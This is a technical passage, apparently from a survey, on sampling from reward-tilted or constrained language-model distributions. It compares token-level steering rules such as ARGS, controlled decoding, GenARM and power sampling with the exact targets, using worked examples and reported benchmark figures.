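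An incomplete constrainer changes the target as well. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) studied a constrainer for the programming language TypeScript that checks data types but rejects some valid programs, including those that call a function before defining it. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% without the mask and 72.3% with it. Of 4,231 programs that a smaller model had written without the mask and that compiled, the constrainer would have rejected 982. One of these called a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it. With the mask on, the model wrote "is", the constrainer rejected the rest of the name, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests something unrelated. An exact sampler could not have produced the original program either, but it could have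 chosen a different opening.

Isolating the token-level error requires comparing two samplers that use the same constrainer. Li and colleagues did so on HumanEval with a repaired version of this TypeScript constrainer. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved 64.15% of the problems under masking, 69.18% with AdapTrack and 65.41% with no mask. When they sampled at random and counted a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, AdapTrack's advantage over masking shrank to 1.6 percentage points. In ordinary code, correcting the bias raised this model's score by about five points at most, far less than in the tests with renamed functions.

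### Multiplying models

For two models with equal weights of one, the token-level product rule is

q(a | s) = p₁(a | s) · p₂(a | s) / L(s)

where the local normaliser L(s) is the probability that two independent draws, one from each model, give the same token. The target multiplies the probabilities of whole responses instead, and its exact next-token rule has an extra factor:

π(a | s) ∝ p₁(a | s) · p₂(a | s) · C(s, a), where C(s, a) = Σ p₁(rest | s, a) · p₂(rest | s, a)

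C is the probability that the two models would produce exactly the same text if each completed the response independently after token a. It is high when both models put most of their probability on the same continuation and low when they spread it over many.

This factor explains why generic phrases did so well in the GPT-2 experiment with the physicist and author prompts. Suppose that under both prompts, the first word is "a" with probability 0.1 and "Carl" with probability 0.02. Multiplying token by token makes "a" 25 times as likely as "Carl". Suppose also that after "Carl", both prompts continue with "Sagan" 90% of the time and share no other continuations, so C is 0.81. After "a", both spread their probability evenly over the same 1,000 phrases, one of which is "great guy", so C is 1,000 · 0.001², or 0.001.

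Under the target, an opening "Carl" is about 32 times as likely as an opening "a", and the complete response "Carl Sagan" is 32,400 times as likely as "a great guy". Under the token-level rule, the complete response "Carl Sagan" is only 40 times as likely. When the probability after "a" is spread over many continuations, rescaling hides that spread. These numbers are invented, but the same mechanism would explain why the token-level scores in the experiment were almost uncorrelated with the reference.

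Chan and colleagues note that most systems for combining language models average the next-token probabilities instead of multiplying them. Averaging at each token also differs from averaging over whole responses, but one can easily sample from the exact average of two response distributions by flipping a coin and having the chosen model write the entire response. Averaging at each token amounts to flipping a new coin for every token, so one model may finish a sentence that the other began. This method doesn't work for a product, because neither model's probabilities alone show in advance which responses will be likely under both.

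Steering with an expert and an anti-expert extends the product rule to division. The sampler multiplies each base probability by

u(s, a) = ( p₊(a | s) / p₋(a | s) )^γ

and rescales, where p₊ is a model with the desired behaviour, p₋ is a model with the undesired behaviour, and γ sets the strength. DExperts, a 2021 method for reducing toxic text, uses one model trained on non-toxic text and another trained on toxic text. Proxy-tuning, from 2024, steers a large model with the ratio between a small tuned model and the same small model before tuning.

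The product of these factors over a response is (p₊(y)/p₋(y))^γ, so the corresponding whole-response target is the base model tilted by that ratio. The token-level rule matches this target exactly if the anti-expert is the base model and γ is 1. The base probabilities then cancel, leaving the expert's distribution, and every local normaliser is 1. In general, the normalisers vary with the prefix. If the expert and anti-expert assign an opening about the same probability, its factor is close to 1, even if the base model usually continues it in a way that is very unlikely under the expert.

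### Sharpening

If both models in a product are the same, the target is p(y)² / Z. This is the earlier target p(y)^α / Z, known as the power distribution, with α = 2. Its token-level counterpart is sampling at a low temperature, 1/α, which raises every next-token probability to the power α and rescales at each step.

Karan and Du call it a common misconception that the two are equivalent, and prove that they differ. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, give the missing factor:

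π(a | s) ∝ p(a | s)^α · ζ(s, a), where ζ(s, a) = Σ p(rest | s, a)^α

The sum runs over all ways of completing the response. ζ is 1 if the base model puts all its probability on one continuation after a, and it shrinks as the probability spreads over more continuations. At α = 2, ζ is the probability that two independently sampled completions are identical. At the last token, there is nothing left to complete, so ζ is 1 for every candidate and the two rules agree.

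Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, give an example with two-token responses and α = 2. The power distribution gives a probability of 0.213 to responses that begin with the token whose continuation is uncertain, while temperature 1/2 gives them 0.308. The following base model produces both figures:

| First token | Base probability | Continuations | Squared probability | ζ | Temperature 1/2 | Power distribution |
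|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.308 | 0.213 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.692 | 0.787 |

Temperature sampling weights each token by its squared probability alone, giving weights of 0.16 and 0.36. The power distribution also multiplies these by ζ, giving 0.080 and 0.295. After normalization, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.094, and KL(q‖π) is 0.024 nats.

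Even a small gap can grow quickly with length. Suppose A leads to ten independent choices between two equally likely tokens, while B leads to one fixed continuation. Then ζ is 1/1,024 after A and 1 after B. Sampling at temperature 1/2 still begins with A 30.8% of the time, while sampling from the power distribution does so only 0.04% of the time. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* expresses the gap between any two tokens through the Rényi entropy of their continuations, a measure of how widely probability is spread. The odds of a against b under the power distribution equal the low-temperature odds multiplied by exp((1 − α) · (H(a) − H(b))), where H is the Rényi entropy of order α. The entropies of independent choices add, so the ratio between the two odds can grow exponentially with the number of choices.

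The two methods can also differ in which first token is most likely. Suppose that one response has probability 0.45 and two others, which share a different first token, have probability 0.275 each. At α = 2, the power distribution starts with the first token of the most likely response 57% of the time, while sampling at temperature 1/2 does so 40% of the time. As α grows without limit, the power distribution puts all its probability on the most likely response. Sampling at temperature 1/α becomes greedy decoding, which picks the other first token because its total probability is 0.55, and ends with a response of probability 0.275.

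Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning. A step can look likely because many continuations follow it, even if each is improbable and the model has no clear way to finish the solution. The power distribution makes such steps less likely to be chosen. But ζ also penalises harmless variety. The ten choices after A might each be between synonyms in a correct proof. They would lower the probability of each exact wording, and therefore the weight of A, even though every version of the proof is equally good. Whether the missing factor helps depends on whether uncertainty about the wording reflects uncertainty about the answer.

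Some evidence suggests that sharpening the probabilities of whole sequences can help. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained models to imitate samples from the power distribution, so that they need only one pass per answer. For a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics, this training added 4.4 percentage points on MATH500, while lowering the temperature brought no improvement. This isn't a clean comparison of the two distributions, because the trained models were sharpened less than intended. The target exponent was 4, but the measured exponents were between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on a training setting.

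Karan and Du instead correct the response by revising it repeatedly. Their algorithm picks a random position in the text, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that compares the two versions' probabilities under the target and under the rewriting process. This procedure, known as Metropolis–Hastings, samples from the power distribution if it is repeated enough times. In bad cases, the number of repetitions needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Ji and colleagues cite a figure of about 8.8 times the computation of ordinary sampling on MATH500.

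Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. At each step, their method takes the most probable candidate tokens, samples several completions after each, and averages p(rest | s, a)^(α−1) over them. Using these averages in the exact rule introduces a bias, because a ratio of averages is not the average of the ratio. With M completions per candidate, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The jackknife, a standard correction that recomputes the estimate with each completion left out in turn, reduces it to the order of 1/M². Ji and colleagues report that their method is more than ten times faster than Karan and Du's. But for long responses, a few highly probable completions can dominate the average, and a small sample may contain none of them. The method can also cut completions short to save time, but the estimate then ignores everything after the cut.

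## Scoring unfinished responses with a reward model

For a reward tilt, the exact rule needs the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's completions after every candidate token, which is expensive to estimate. Most methods instead compute a score R(s, a) for the prefix that token a would create, add a multiple of it to the token's log-probability, and rescale:

q(a | s) = p(a | s) · exp(w · R(s, a)) / L(s)

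The weight w sets the steering strength and corresponds to 1/β. To save time, the sampler often scores only the k tokens with the highest base probability.

The methods differ mainly in what they use as R. Writing E_p[ · | s, a ] for the average over the base model's completions of the extended prefix, the main choices are:

- a reward model trained only on complete responses and applied to unfinished text: R(s, a) = r(s, a)
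- a reward model trained on prefixes: R(s, a) = r_pre(s, a)
- the expected reward: R(s, a) = E_p[ r(y) | s, a ]
- the log of the expected exponentiated reward: R(s, a) = β · log E_p[ exp(r(y)/β) | s, a ]
- the token's log-probability under a second language model ρ: R(s, a) = log ρ(a | s)

The exact score is the log of the expected exponentiated reward. With w = 1/β, this score makes exp(w · R) equal to the future value V(s, a), so the formula becomes the exact next-token rule.

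If R scores the whole prefix, we can subtract R(s), the score of the text so far, from every candidate's score without changing the token probabilities, because normalisation cancels it. Suppose that the score of a complete response is its reward, the score of an empty one is zero, and w = 1/β. The factors along a response then multiply to the tilt, exp(r(y)/β), so the earlier formula for the bias, q(y)/π(y) = Z/W(y), still holds. The scores of unfinished text affect the result only through the local normalisers.

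### Reward models trained on complete responses

A reward model usually learns from pairs of complete responses in which a person has marked the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, y is preferred to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, 2024) applies a reward model trained on complete responses directly to unfinished text. Its greedy version takes the token with the highest combined score instead of sampling. It remains a common baseline. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs it with 25 candidates per token and w set to 0.5 or 1.

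The training pairs compare only complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can fit these comparisons perfectly and still give any score to an unfinished response. In their extreme case, every prefix scores zero and only the complete response gets its proper reward. The sampler then follows the base model until the last token and uses the reward to steer only that token, which is too late if the response went wrong in its first sentence.

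The theorem shows only that the data do not determine prefix scores. A neural network still gives half a summary some score, and that score could be sensible. To test this, Rashid and colleagues divided 40 pairs of summaries into four equal groups. They cut the summaries in three groups at 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, respectively, and left the fourth group whole. Two people then chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's preferences matched theirs on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, no better than chance. The test is small, with about ten pairs at each length, but the drop is in the expected direction.

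### Training on prefixes

As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues propose PARGS, which cuts both responses in a pair to their first i tokens and trains the reward model to score the winner's prefix higher. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores reflects how often, in the data, a response that continues the first prefix beats one that continues the second.

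This pins the scores down, but not at the values that the target needs. Rashid and colleagues prove that the resulting rule has the form

q(a | s) ∝ πᵢ(s, a) / πᵢ₋₁(s), where πᵢ(prefix) = p(prefix) · exp(r_pre(prefix)/β) / Zᵢ

Here i is the length of the extended prefix, and πᵢ is a separate tilted distribution over prefixes of that length. The exact rule is also a ratio, π(s, a)/π(s), but both terms come from a single distribution over complete responses. The two rules would agree only if exp(r_pre(s)/β) equaled the average of exp(r_pre(s, a)/β) over the next token, up to a constant for each length. Future values automatically satisfy this condition, but prefix training does not enforce it.

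Rashid and colleagues regard the mismatch as a tradeoff for a fast rule, and argue that none of the distributions πᵢ is better than the others. That seems right if the designer has no particular target in mind, but choosing a reward tilt over complete responses already selects one of these distributions.

In the 2024 tests, prefix training helped most on summaries. With GPT2-large as the base model, average reward was −0.11 without steering, 1.57 with ARGS, 2.36 with PARGS, and 2.2 with Best-of-10. On a dialogue dataset with Llama-2-7B, Best-of-10 scored 0.17, far above PARGS at −0.88 and ARGS at −0.97. The difference between PARGS and ARGS was well within the noise.

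### Expected reward

Several methods train a scorer to predict how a response will turn out. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) handles yes-or-no attributes. It uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, then multiplies each token's base probability by that estimate. For a hard constraint, this is the exact rule with the classifier's estimate in place of the true future value.

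*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), or RAD, trains GPT-2 small to predict a text's final reward from each of its prefixes, using a squared-error loss. The mean minimizes squared error, so RAD's score approximates the expected reward of training texts that share the prefix. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) use the base model's completions instead, so their score approximates E_p[ r(y) | s, a ]. They train it with either CD-FUDGE or CD-Q. CD-FUDGE trains the score at every prefix of a sampled response to match that response's reward. CD-Q uses the fact that a prefix's expected reward is the average of the expected rewards one token later, so it can learn from existing text without sampling new completions.

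Controlled decoding then exponentiates the estimate, whereas FUDGE multiplies by it. This matters even for a yes-or-no attribute, because exponentiating responds to the difference between two probabilities, while the target depends on their ratio. In the earlier example, 20% of completions were harmless after A and 90% after B. Multiplying by these shares raises the odds of B by a factor of 4.5, and exponentiating them does the same if w is 2.15. If the shares were 2% and 9%, the exact factor would still be 4.5, but exponentiating with the same w would give only 1.16.

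For a reward tilt, the expected reward is the wrong score even if the estimate is perfect. Take two equally likely first tokens, with β = 1. After A, the base model finishes with a reward of 0 or 4, each half the time, and after B the reward is always 2. The expected reward is 2 in both cases, so A and B keep a probability of 0.5 each. But the future values are

V(A) = (e⁰ + e⁴)/2 = 27.8 and V(B) = e² = 7.4

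so the target gives A a probability of 27.8/35.2, or 0.79. If the sampler treats the last token correctly, the total variation distance is 0.29 and the KL divergence 0.205 nats.

The exact score and the expected reward make different assumptions about the rest of the response. The exact score assumes that optimal steering continues, since it equals the best attainable value of average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the prefix onward, by the algebra used earlier for the penalised objective. After A, optimal steering reaches the reward of 4 about 98% of the time, for an average reward of 3.93 and a KL penalty of 0.60. The difference, 3.33, is log V(A). The expected reward assumes that steering stops after the next token and the base model writes the rest.

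Controlled decoding optimises the same objective. At each prefix, it chooses the next-token distribution that maximises w times the expected reward when the base model finishes the response, minus the KL divergence of that distribution from the base model's next-token distribution. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the unique solution is p(a | s) · exp(w · E_p[ r(y) | s, a ]), rescaled to sum to one over a, and note that this formulation is more restrictive than the whole-response one.

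So a designer who plans to steer one token and leave the rest to the base model should use the expected reward. Even when steering continues, the expected reward has the practical advantage of being easier to learn, because an average of exponentials can depend almost entirely on rare completions. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and β = 1, exp(r/β) can reach 22,000, and one completion in a thousand may supply most of the average. Exponentiating a score also amplifies its errors, so overrating that completion distorts the exact score much more than the expected reward. This is one reason *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a hard threshold instead.

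The choice hardly matters when β is large and steering is therefore weak. The exact score is then roughly the expected reward plus the reward's variance divided by 2β, and at β = 10 the target gives A a probability of only 0.505. As β shrinks toward zero, the exact score approaches the reward of the best possible completion.

### Scoring by the best completion

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, scores a prefix by the reward of its best completion, whatever the value of β. It justifies this with a counterexample in which one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance and another always leads to 4. Controlled decoding favours the second because its expected reward is 4 rather than 0, but only the first can lead to the best response.

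Prefix training can fail similarly. Suppose the data contain three comparisons. In one, the best response beats a mediocre one. In the other two, the mediocre response beats bad responses that begin like the best one. The best response's prefix then loses two of the three comparisons and gets a lower score than the mediocre response's prefix. The new method, FaRMA, avoids both failures by training a prefix's score to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions.

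Whether favouring the sure reward of 4 is a mistake depends on β. If the two prefixes are equally likely under the base model, the reward-tilted target gives the risky one a probability of 0.79 at β = 1 and 0.44 at β = 10, and the two are equally probable near β = 3. Rashid and colleagues object that a score shouldn't depend on the base model, since that is the model we are trying to improve. But the target depends on the base model by design, because it includes a penalty for drifting from that model. The best-completion score is the same whether the best completion is likely or has one chance in a million. In the example with rewards of 0, 4 and 2, it gives A a probability of 0.88, more than the target's 0.79.

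### Rewards built from next-token probabilities

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid scoring prefixes altogether. Their autoregressive reward model is a second language model ρ, and the reward of a response is its log-probability under ρ, so it splits into one term per token:

r(y) = log ρ(y₁) + log ρ(y₂ | y₁) + …

Training uses ordinary comparisons of complete responses. A model trained on harmlessness comparisons gave high scores to tokens such as "respect" and "kind" and a low score to "cruel".

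Xu and colleagues prove that every reward has an equivalent in this form that gives the same target. Subtracting log Σ exp(r(y)) from every reward makes the exponentiated rewards sum to one, so they form a probability distribution, and the constant cancels when the target is normalised. The theorem does not remove the sampling error. The target is p(y) · ρ(y)^(1/β) / Z, but GenARM uses the token-level product rule from the last section, which omits a factor for the overlap between the two models' continuations. In the example, suppose B has just one completion. Then ρ(A) is (1 + e⁴)/(1 + e⁴ + e²), or 0.88, and GenARM's rule also gives A that probability. The missing factor is 0.5 after A and 1 after B, and including it lowers the probability to the correct 0.79. The error arises because ρ sums the exponentiated rewards of all completions, whereas the future value averages them under the base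 model.

| Score | A | B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-response reward model | undetermined | undetermined | any |
| Prefix-trained reward model | equal to B | equal to A | 0.50 |
| Expected reward | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Exact score | 3.33 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Best completion | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Next-token log-probability | −0.12 | −2.14 | 0.88 |

The row for prefix training assumes that the compared responses come from the base model and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. A response starting with A then beats one starting with B exactly half the time.

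*PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) keep GenARM's reward formula and extend it to several goals whose weights a user can change during generation.

A related score compares a tuned model with the model it came from. We saw earlier that π(s) = p(s) · V(s)/Z, so if tuning had reached the target exactly, β times the log ratio of the two models' prefix probabilities would be the exact score up to a constant. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio from a pair of small models to guide a tree search with a larger one. But the larger model continues prefixes differently, so its future values are different. The search also looks for the single best response instead of sampling from a target.

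### Model calls per token

A reward model that outputs a single number must run once for each candidate, so ten candidates require ten calls per token. RAD reduces the computation in each call by caching its computations for the existing prefix and processing only the new token. A scorer with one output per vocabulary entry, as in FaRMA and GenARM, scores all candidates in a single call. Controlled decoding can also use such a scorer. No comparably efficient method computes the exact score.

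The 2025 tests by Rashid and colleagues show the difference on Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and ten candidates per token. The calls are averages per response, and the times are totals for the whole test:

| Method | Base model calls | Reward model calls | Minutes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 2 | 0.98 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 1.46 |
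| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 31 | 1.56 |
| Controlled decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |

FaRMA's score was also close to the 2.08 of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which retrains the model on the same kind of comparisons. The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.19, so FaRMA's lead over ARGS and PARGS is fairly clear, but the difference between ARGS and PARGS is not.

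Time and computation aren't proportional to the number of calls. When Xu and colleagues generated 128 tokens with 7-billion-parameter models, GenARM took 7.3 seconds and ARGS took 7.7, presumably because the hardware scored the candidates in parallel. Transfer-Q, which writes a 20-token continuation for each of ten candidates before scoring it, took 130.5 seconds. Using a small reward model also reduces the added computation. In the 2024 tests with Llama-2-7B, ten calls per token to a reward model about twenty times smaller added 47% to the base model's computation, while Best-of-10 added 900%.

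### Recent comparisons

GenARM did well against older token-level rules. On 300 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses 65% of the time and those of ARGS 26% of the time. When the comparison was with DPO, it preferred GenARM 48% of the time and DPO 45%. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could also steer a 70-billion-parameter base model, recovering more than 70% of the improvement that DPO achieved by retraining the large model.

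Rankings of the other scores conflict. In both papers by Rashid and colleagues, controlled decoding had the lowest average reward of the steering methods on every dataset where they compared averages. But in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found CD-Q the strongest of three token-level methods, ahead of ARGS and PARGS, which they attribute to its estimate of expected future reward. The training may matter as much as the formula. The 2024 tests used CD-FUDGE, while Chittepu and colleagues wrote their own version of CD-Q, with one output per vocabulary entry. Best-of-N outperformed all three token-level methods in their tests.

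A method can also achieve a high average reward by aiming at something other than the reward-tilted target. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) starts from a DPO-tuned model and chooses, among its reasonably probable tokens, the one whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. With one Llama model on the UltraFeedback dataset, this scored 2.21, against 0.85 for Best-of-2 with similar computation. The method is meant to avoid the target's pull toward the base model, which can make a worse response more likely than a better one, so its higher score is not evidence that it samples from the target more accurately.

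Average reward is informative about accuracy when reported with the KL divergence from the base model, because a sampler's shortfall on the penalised objective is β · KL(q‖π). Mudgal and colleagues plotted both quantities, using a function of response length as the reward to avoid errors in a learned reward model. Token-level controlled decoding achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence than DPO, but a worse one than blockwise CD-Q, which samples several continuations of a fixed length from the base model, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. With six continuations per block, the blockwise method roughly matched Best-of-50. The divergences for Best-of-N and the blockwise method were upper bounds, so their true advantage over token-level steering may have been larger than it appears in the plot.

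## How small errors in the value estimate grow with response length

A trained scorer of unfinished text gives at best an estimate V̂(s) of the future value V(s). Putting the estimate into the exact rule gives

q(a | s) = p(a | s) · V̂(s, a) / L(s)

where L(s) is the local normaliser. Rohatgi and colleagues asked how far q can stray from the target when the estimate is good everywhere. In their main setting, V̂(s)/V(s) lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε for every prefix s. An error of this kind has little effect on any one token, but the effects can add up over a response.

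### An estimate that slightly favours one letter

The first example reuses the base model that writes a, b and c with equal probability and the target that forbids c. The true future value of an acceptable prefix is (2/3)^k, where k is the number of letters still to come. Suppose the estimate is correct except when the latest letter is a, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The token-level rule then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) at every step, instead of 1/2. This probability is 0.524 for ε = 0.1.

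The letters are independent, so the probability of an acceptable response depends only on how many a's it contains. The total variation distance between q and the target therefore equals the distance between the two distributions of that count. In 100 letters, the target averages 50 a's and the rule averages 52.4, both with a standard deviation of about 5. If we approximate the counts as normal, with means d apart and a common standard deviation σ, the distance is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Here it is 2Φ(0.238) − 1, or 0.19. With four times as many letters, the gap between the means quadruples but the standard deviation only doubles.

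| Letters | Average a's, target | Average a's, rule | Standard deviation | Total variation | KL(q‖π), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 838.1 | 20 | 0.66 | 1.81 |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance grows at least in proportion to ε√n for a response of n tokens, until it reaches a constant. They also prove that the KL divergence is at most 2n · log(1 + ε) for any estimate of this accuracy. For ε = 0.1 and 100 tokens, this bound is 19 nats, far above the 0.11 in the example.

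In this example, as we saw earlier, blocking c is enough to sample exactly from the target. Adding a value estimate makes the sampler worse, even though the estimate is never more than 10% off. With factors u(s, a) = V̂(s, a)/V̂(s), exact values give a local normaliser of 1 everywhere. The estimate gives 0.955 after an a and 1.05 after a b, so the rule produces responses with many a's too often.

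### An estimate that is one token late

In the second example, the base model writes n random bits, the reward is the share of ones, and β = 1/n. The tilt is then e raised to the number of ones, so under the target each bit is a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), about 0.73. The value estimate for a prefix is the true future value of that prefix with its last bit removed.

Such an estimate is off by at most a factor of 1.86, but it gives tokens 0 and 1 the same score at every step, so there is no steering and q is the base model. The KL divergence from the target is 0.12 nats per token. For 100 tokens it reaches 12 nats, and the total variation distance is about 0.99. On the penalised objective, the sampler scores 0.50 at any length, while the best possible score is 0.62.

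Delays of this sort are plausible because a finished step is often easier to judge than an unfinished one. To produce such a delay through training, Rohatgi and colleagues built a task from blocks of four or five bits. The base model picks all but the last bit of each block at random, then sets the last bit to 1 if the others contain an odd number of ones and to 0 otherwise. The target requires every block to end in 0. The second-to-last bit determines whether a block is acceptable, but the result is visible only one bit later.

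Neural networks are slow to learn to tell odd counts from even ones, so for much of training the value estimate distinguished bad blocks from good ones only after the last bit. If an estimate had only this flaw, the token-level rule would choose the last bit of each block at random. About one attempt in 256 would then succeed with eight blocks, and one in 1,024 with ten.

### Estimates that do not amplify error

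Some estimates avoid this growth. Call an estimate consistent if its value at every prefix is the average of its values one token later:

V̂(s) = Σ p(a | s) · V̂(s, a), summed over all tokens a

True future values have this property. Conversely, a consistent estimate is the exact future value for the tilt given by its own scores for complete responses. The token-level rule then samples exactly from that tilt's target, so the only remaining error is the difference between that tilt and the intended one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at most √(2 · log(1 + ε)), which does not depend on length. A direct calculation gives the tighter bound ε/(2 + ε), so if a consistent estimate is always within 10% of the true value, the distance is at most 0.048 for 100 tokens or 10,000. The estimate in the three-letter example isn't consistent, because after an a it is 1.1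 times the true value, while its average one letter later is only 1.05 times the true value.

Regression on sampled completions has no built-in reason to give a consistent estimate. One can instead build the estimate from the next-token probabilities of a tuned model ρ:

V̂(s, a) = V̂(s) · ρ(a | s) / p(a | s)

This is consistent for any ρ because ρ's probabilities sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that value estimates built from next-token probabilities steer individual tokens better than separately trained estimates do.

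Steering with this estimate only reproduces ρ, as happens with an expert whose anti-expert is the base model. The explanation doesn't cover using the ratio ρ/p on a different model or raising it to a power, because either change generally breaks the consistency. It also doesn't cover GenARM's rule, because that rule uses a power of ρ instead of ρ/p.

### Deleting tokens at random

For estimates that are not consistent, Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. We can arrange all prefixes in a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and complete responses at the tips. Token-level steering only moves away from the root, while VGB can also delete the latest token. At a prefix s, it gives

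- each one-token extension (s, a) the weight p(a | s) · V̂(s, a)
- the prefix without its last token the weight V̂(s)

and picks one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight. From the root it can only add a token, and from a complete response it can only delete one. The version that they analyse also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm returns the current text if it is complete and otherwise starts again.

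With exact values, the extensions' weights would add up to V(s), and the walk would be equally likely to add or delete. Errors in the estimate shift this balance in a way that corrects them. In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, the walk still adds *a* too often, but it deletes a letter with probability 51.2% after an *a* and 48.8% after a *b*. In the delayed example, the estimate is no help in choosing a bit, but one step later it reflects which bit the walk chose. The walk deletes 65% of the time from a prefix ending in 0 and 41% of the time from a prefix ending in 1.

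For complete responses, the correction is exact. We can assign the weight p(t) · V̂(t) to the link between any prefix t and its parent, which is t without its last token. Multiplying every move's weight at s by p(s) leaves the move probabilities unchanged and turns the weights into link weights. VGB is therefore a random walk on a network of weighted links, which in the long run visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response y has only one link, with weight p(y) · V̂(y). If the final score is exact, this equals p(y) · τ(y), so the walk visits complete responses in the target proportions. Errors at unfinished prefixes affect only how long the walk takes to settle and how much time it spends on unfinished text.

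If the final score is also an estimate, the walk converges to the target that this estimate defines. If the estimate is off by at most a factor of κ, each response's probability is off by at most a factor of κ², regardless of length.

The method generalises Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum's 1989 random walk, which uses approximate counts of a problem's solutions to draw solutions almost uniformly.

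### Running time and the weaker guarantee

A walk that adds and deletes about equally often needs on the order of n² steps to cover a distance of n. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that n² · (1 + ε)⁴ steps, up to constant and logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the completed responses arbitrarily close to the target. A larger error ε raises this bound on the number of steps but doesn't limit the final accuracy.

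A single run of the walk often ends on an unfinished response. With exact values, the walk spends only 1/(2n) of its time at complete responses, where n is the response length in tokens. That is 0.5% for 100 tokens. Counting repeated runs, the total number of steps therefore grows as n³. Making the walk stay longer at complete responses would reduce this to n².

The theorem requires the estimate to be accurate at every prefix, which training can't ensure. A second theorem requires only that V̂/V and V/V̂ each average at most 1 + ε over the target's prefixes of each length, and it doesn't require an exact final score. However, the proven running time rises to about n⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. Except for responses that make up a fraction δ of the target's probability, VGB produces each response with at least δ/(48n(1 + ε)²) times its target probability. With n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, a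 typical response could be about 58,000 times less likely than under the target. The guarantee is mainly useful with Best-of-N, because if good responses are not exponentially rare, drawing enough samples and keeping the best gives nearly the target's average reward.

Ordinary training does not guarantee even this condition. Regression on the base model's completions controls the average error on text the base model writes, but that text may almost never include the prefixes that matter under the target. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this average accuracy is not enough for any algorithm that relies on the estimate.

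A value estimate can also have small absolute errors and still fail to guide decoding. Suppose the base model writes 100 random bits and only one string is acceptable. An estimate of zero for every prefix of up to 50 bits is never wrong by more than 10⁻¹⁵, but it doesn't help find the first half of the string.

### Tests on letters and brackets

The experiments use a simpler version of VGB that stops at the first complete response it reaches. This avoids choosing a number of steps, but the exactness proof no longer applies. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can bias the output.

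The first test with a trained value estimate instead of a constructed one reused the three-letter task. Small neural networks learned the estimate from 500, 1,000 or 10,000 base-model strings of 5 to 10 letters. At length 10, only 1.7% of such strings avoid c, so 500 samples contain about nine acceptable ones. VGB and token-level steering both used the true score for the last letter, so every string they returned was acceptable. VGB had the lower KL divergence from the target, and its advantage grew with length. Its step count grew roughly as the square of the string length with the largest training set, and considerably faster with small ones.

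For the bracket task, they trained a small language model on balanced strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square and 20% round. They then asked it to complete an opening made only of round brackets, which the model handled badly. The value estimate came from 10,000 of its completions. The samplers had no access to the true score, and each produced 3,000 strings:

| Method | Steps per string | Correct | Distinct correct strings |
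|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-level steering | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |

Keeping the highest-scoring of eight candidates at each step produced correct strings most often, but nearly all of them were repeats. VGB was almost as accurate and kept the variety, but it took 23 times as many steps as token-level steering. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut VGB's steps by a factor of five.

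A further test, this time with the true score at the end, used 12 difficult openings and compared how often an opening bracket appeared at each position with its frequency under the target. VGB had a lower error than token-level steering on all 12, with an average of 0.25 against 0.39. The momentum version did no better than token-level steering in this test, so it was faster but less accurate than VGB.

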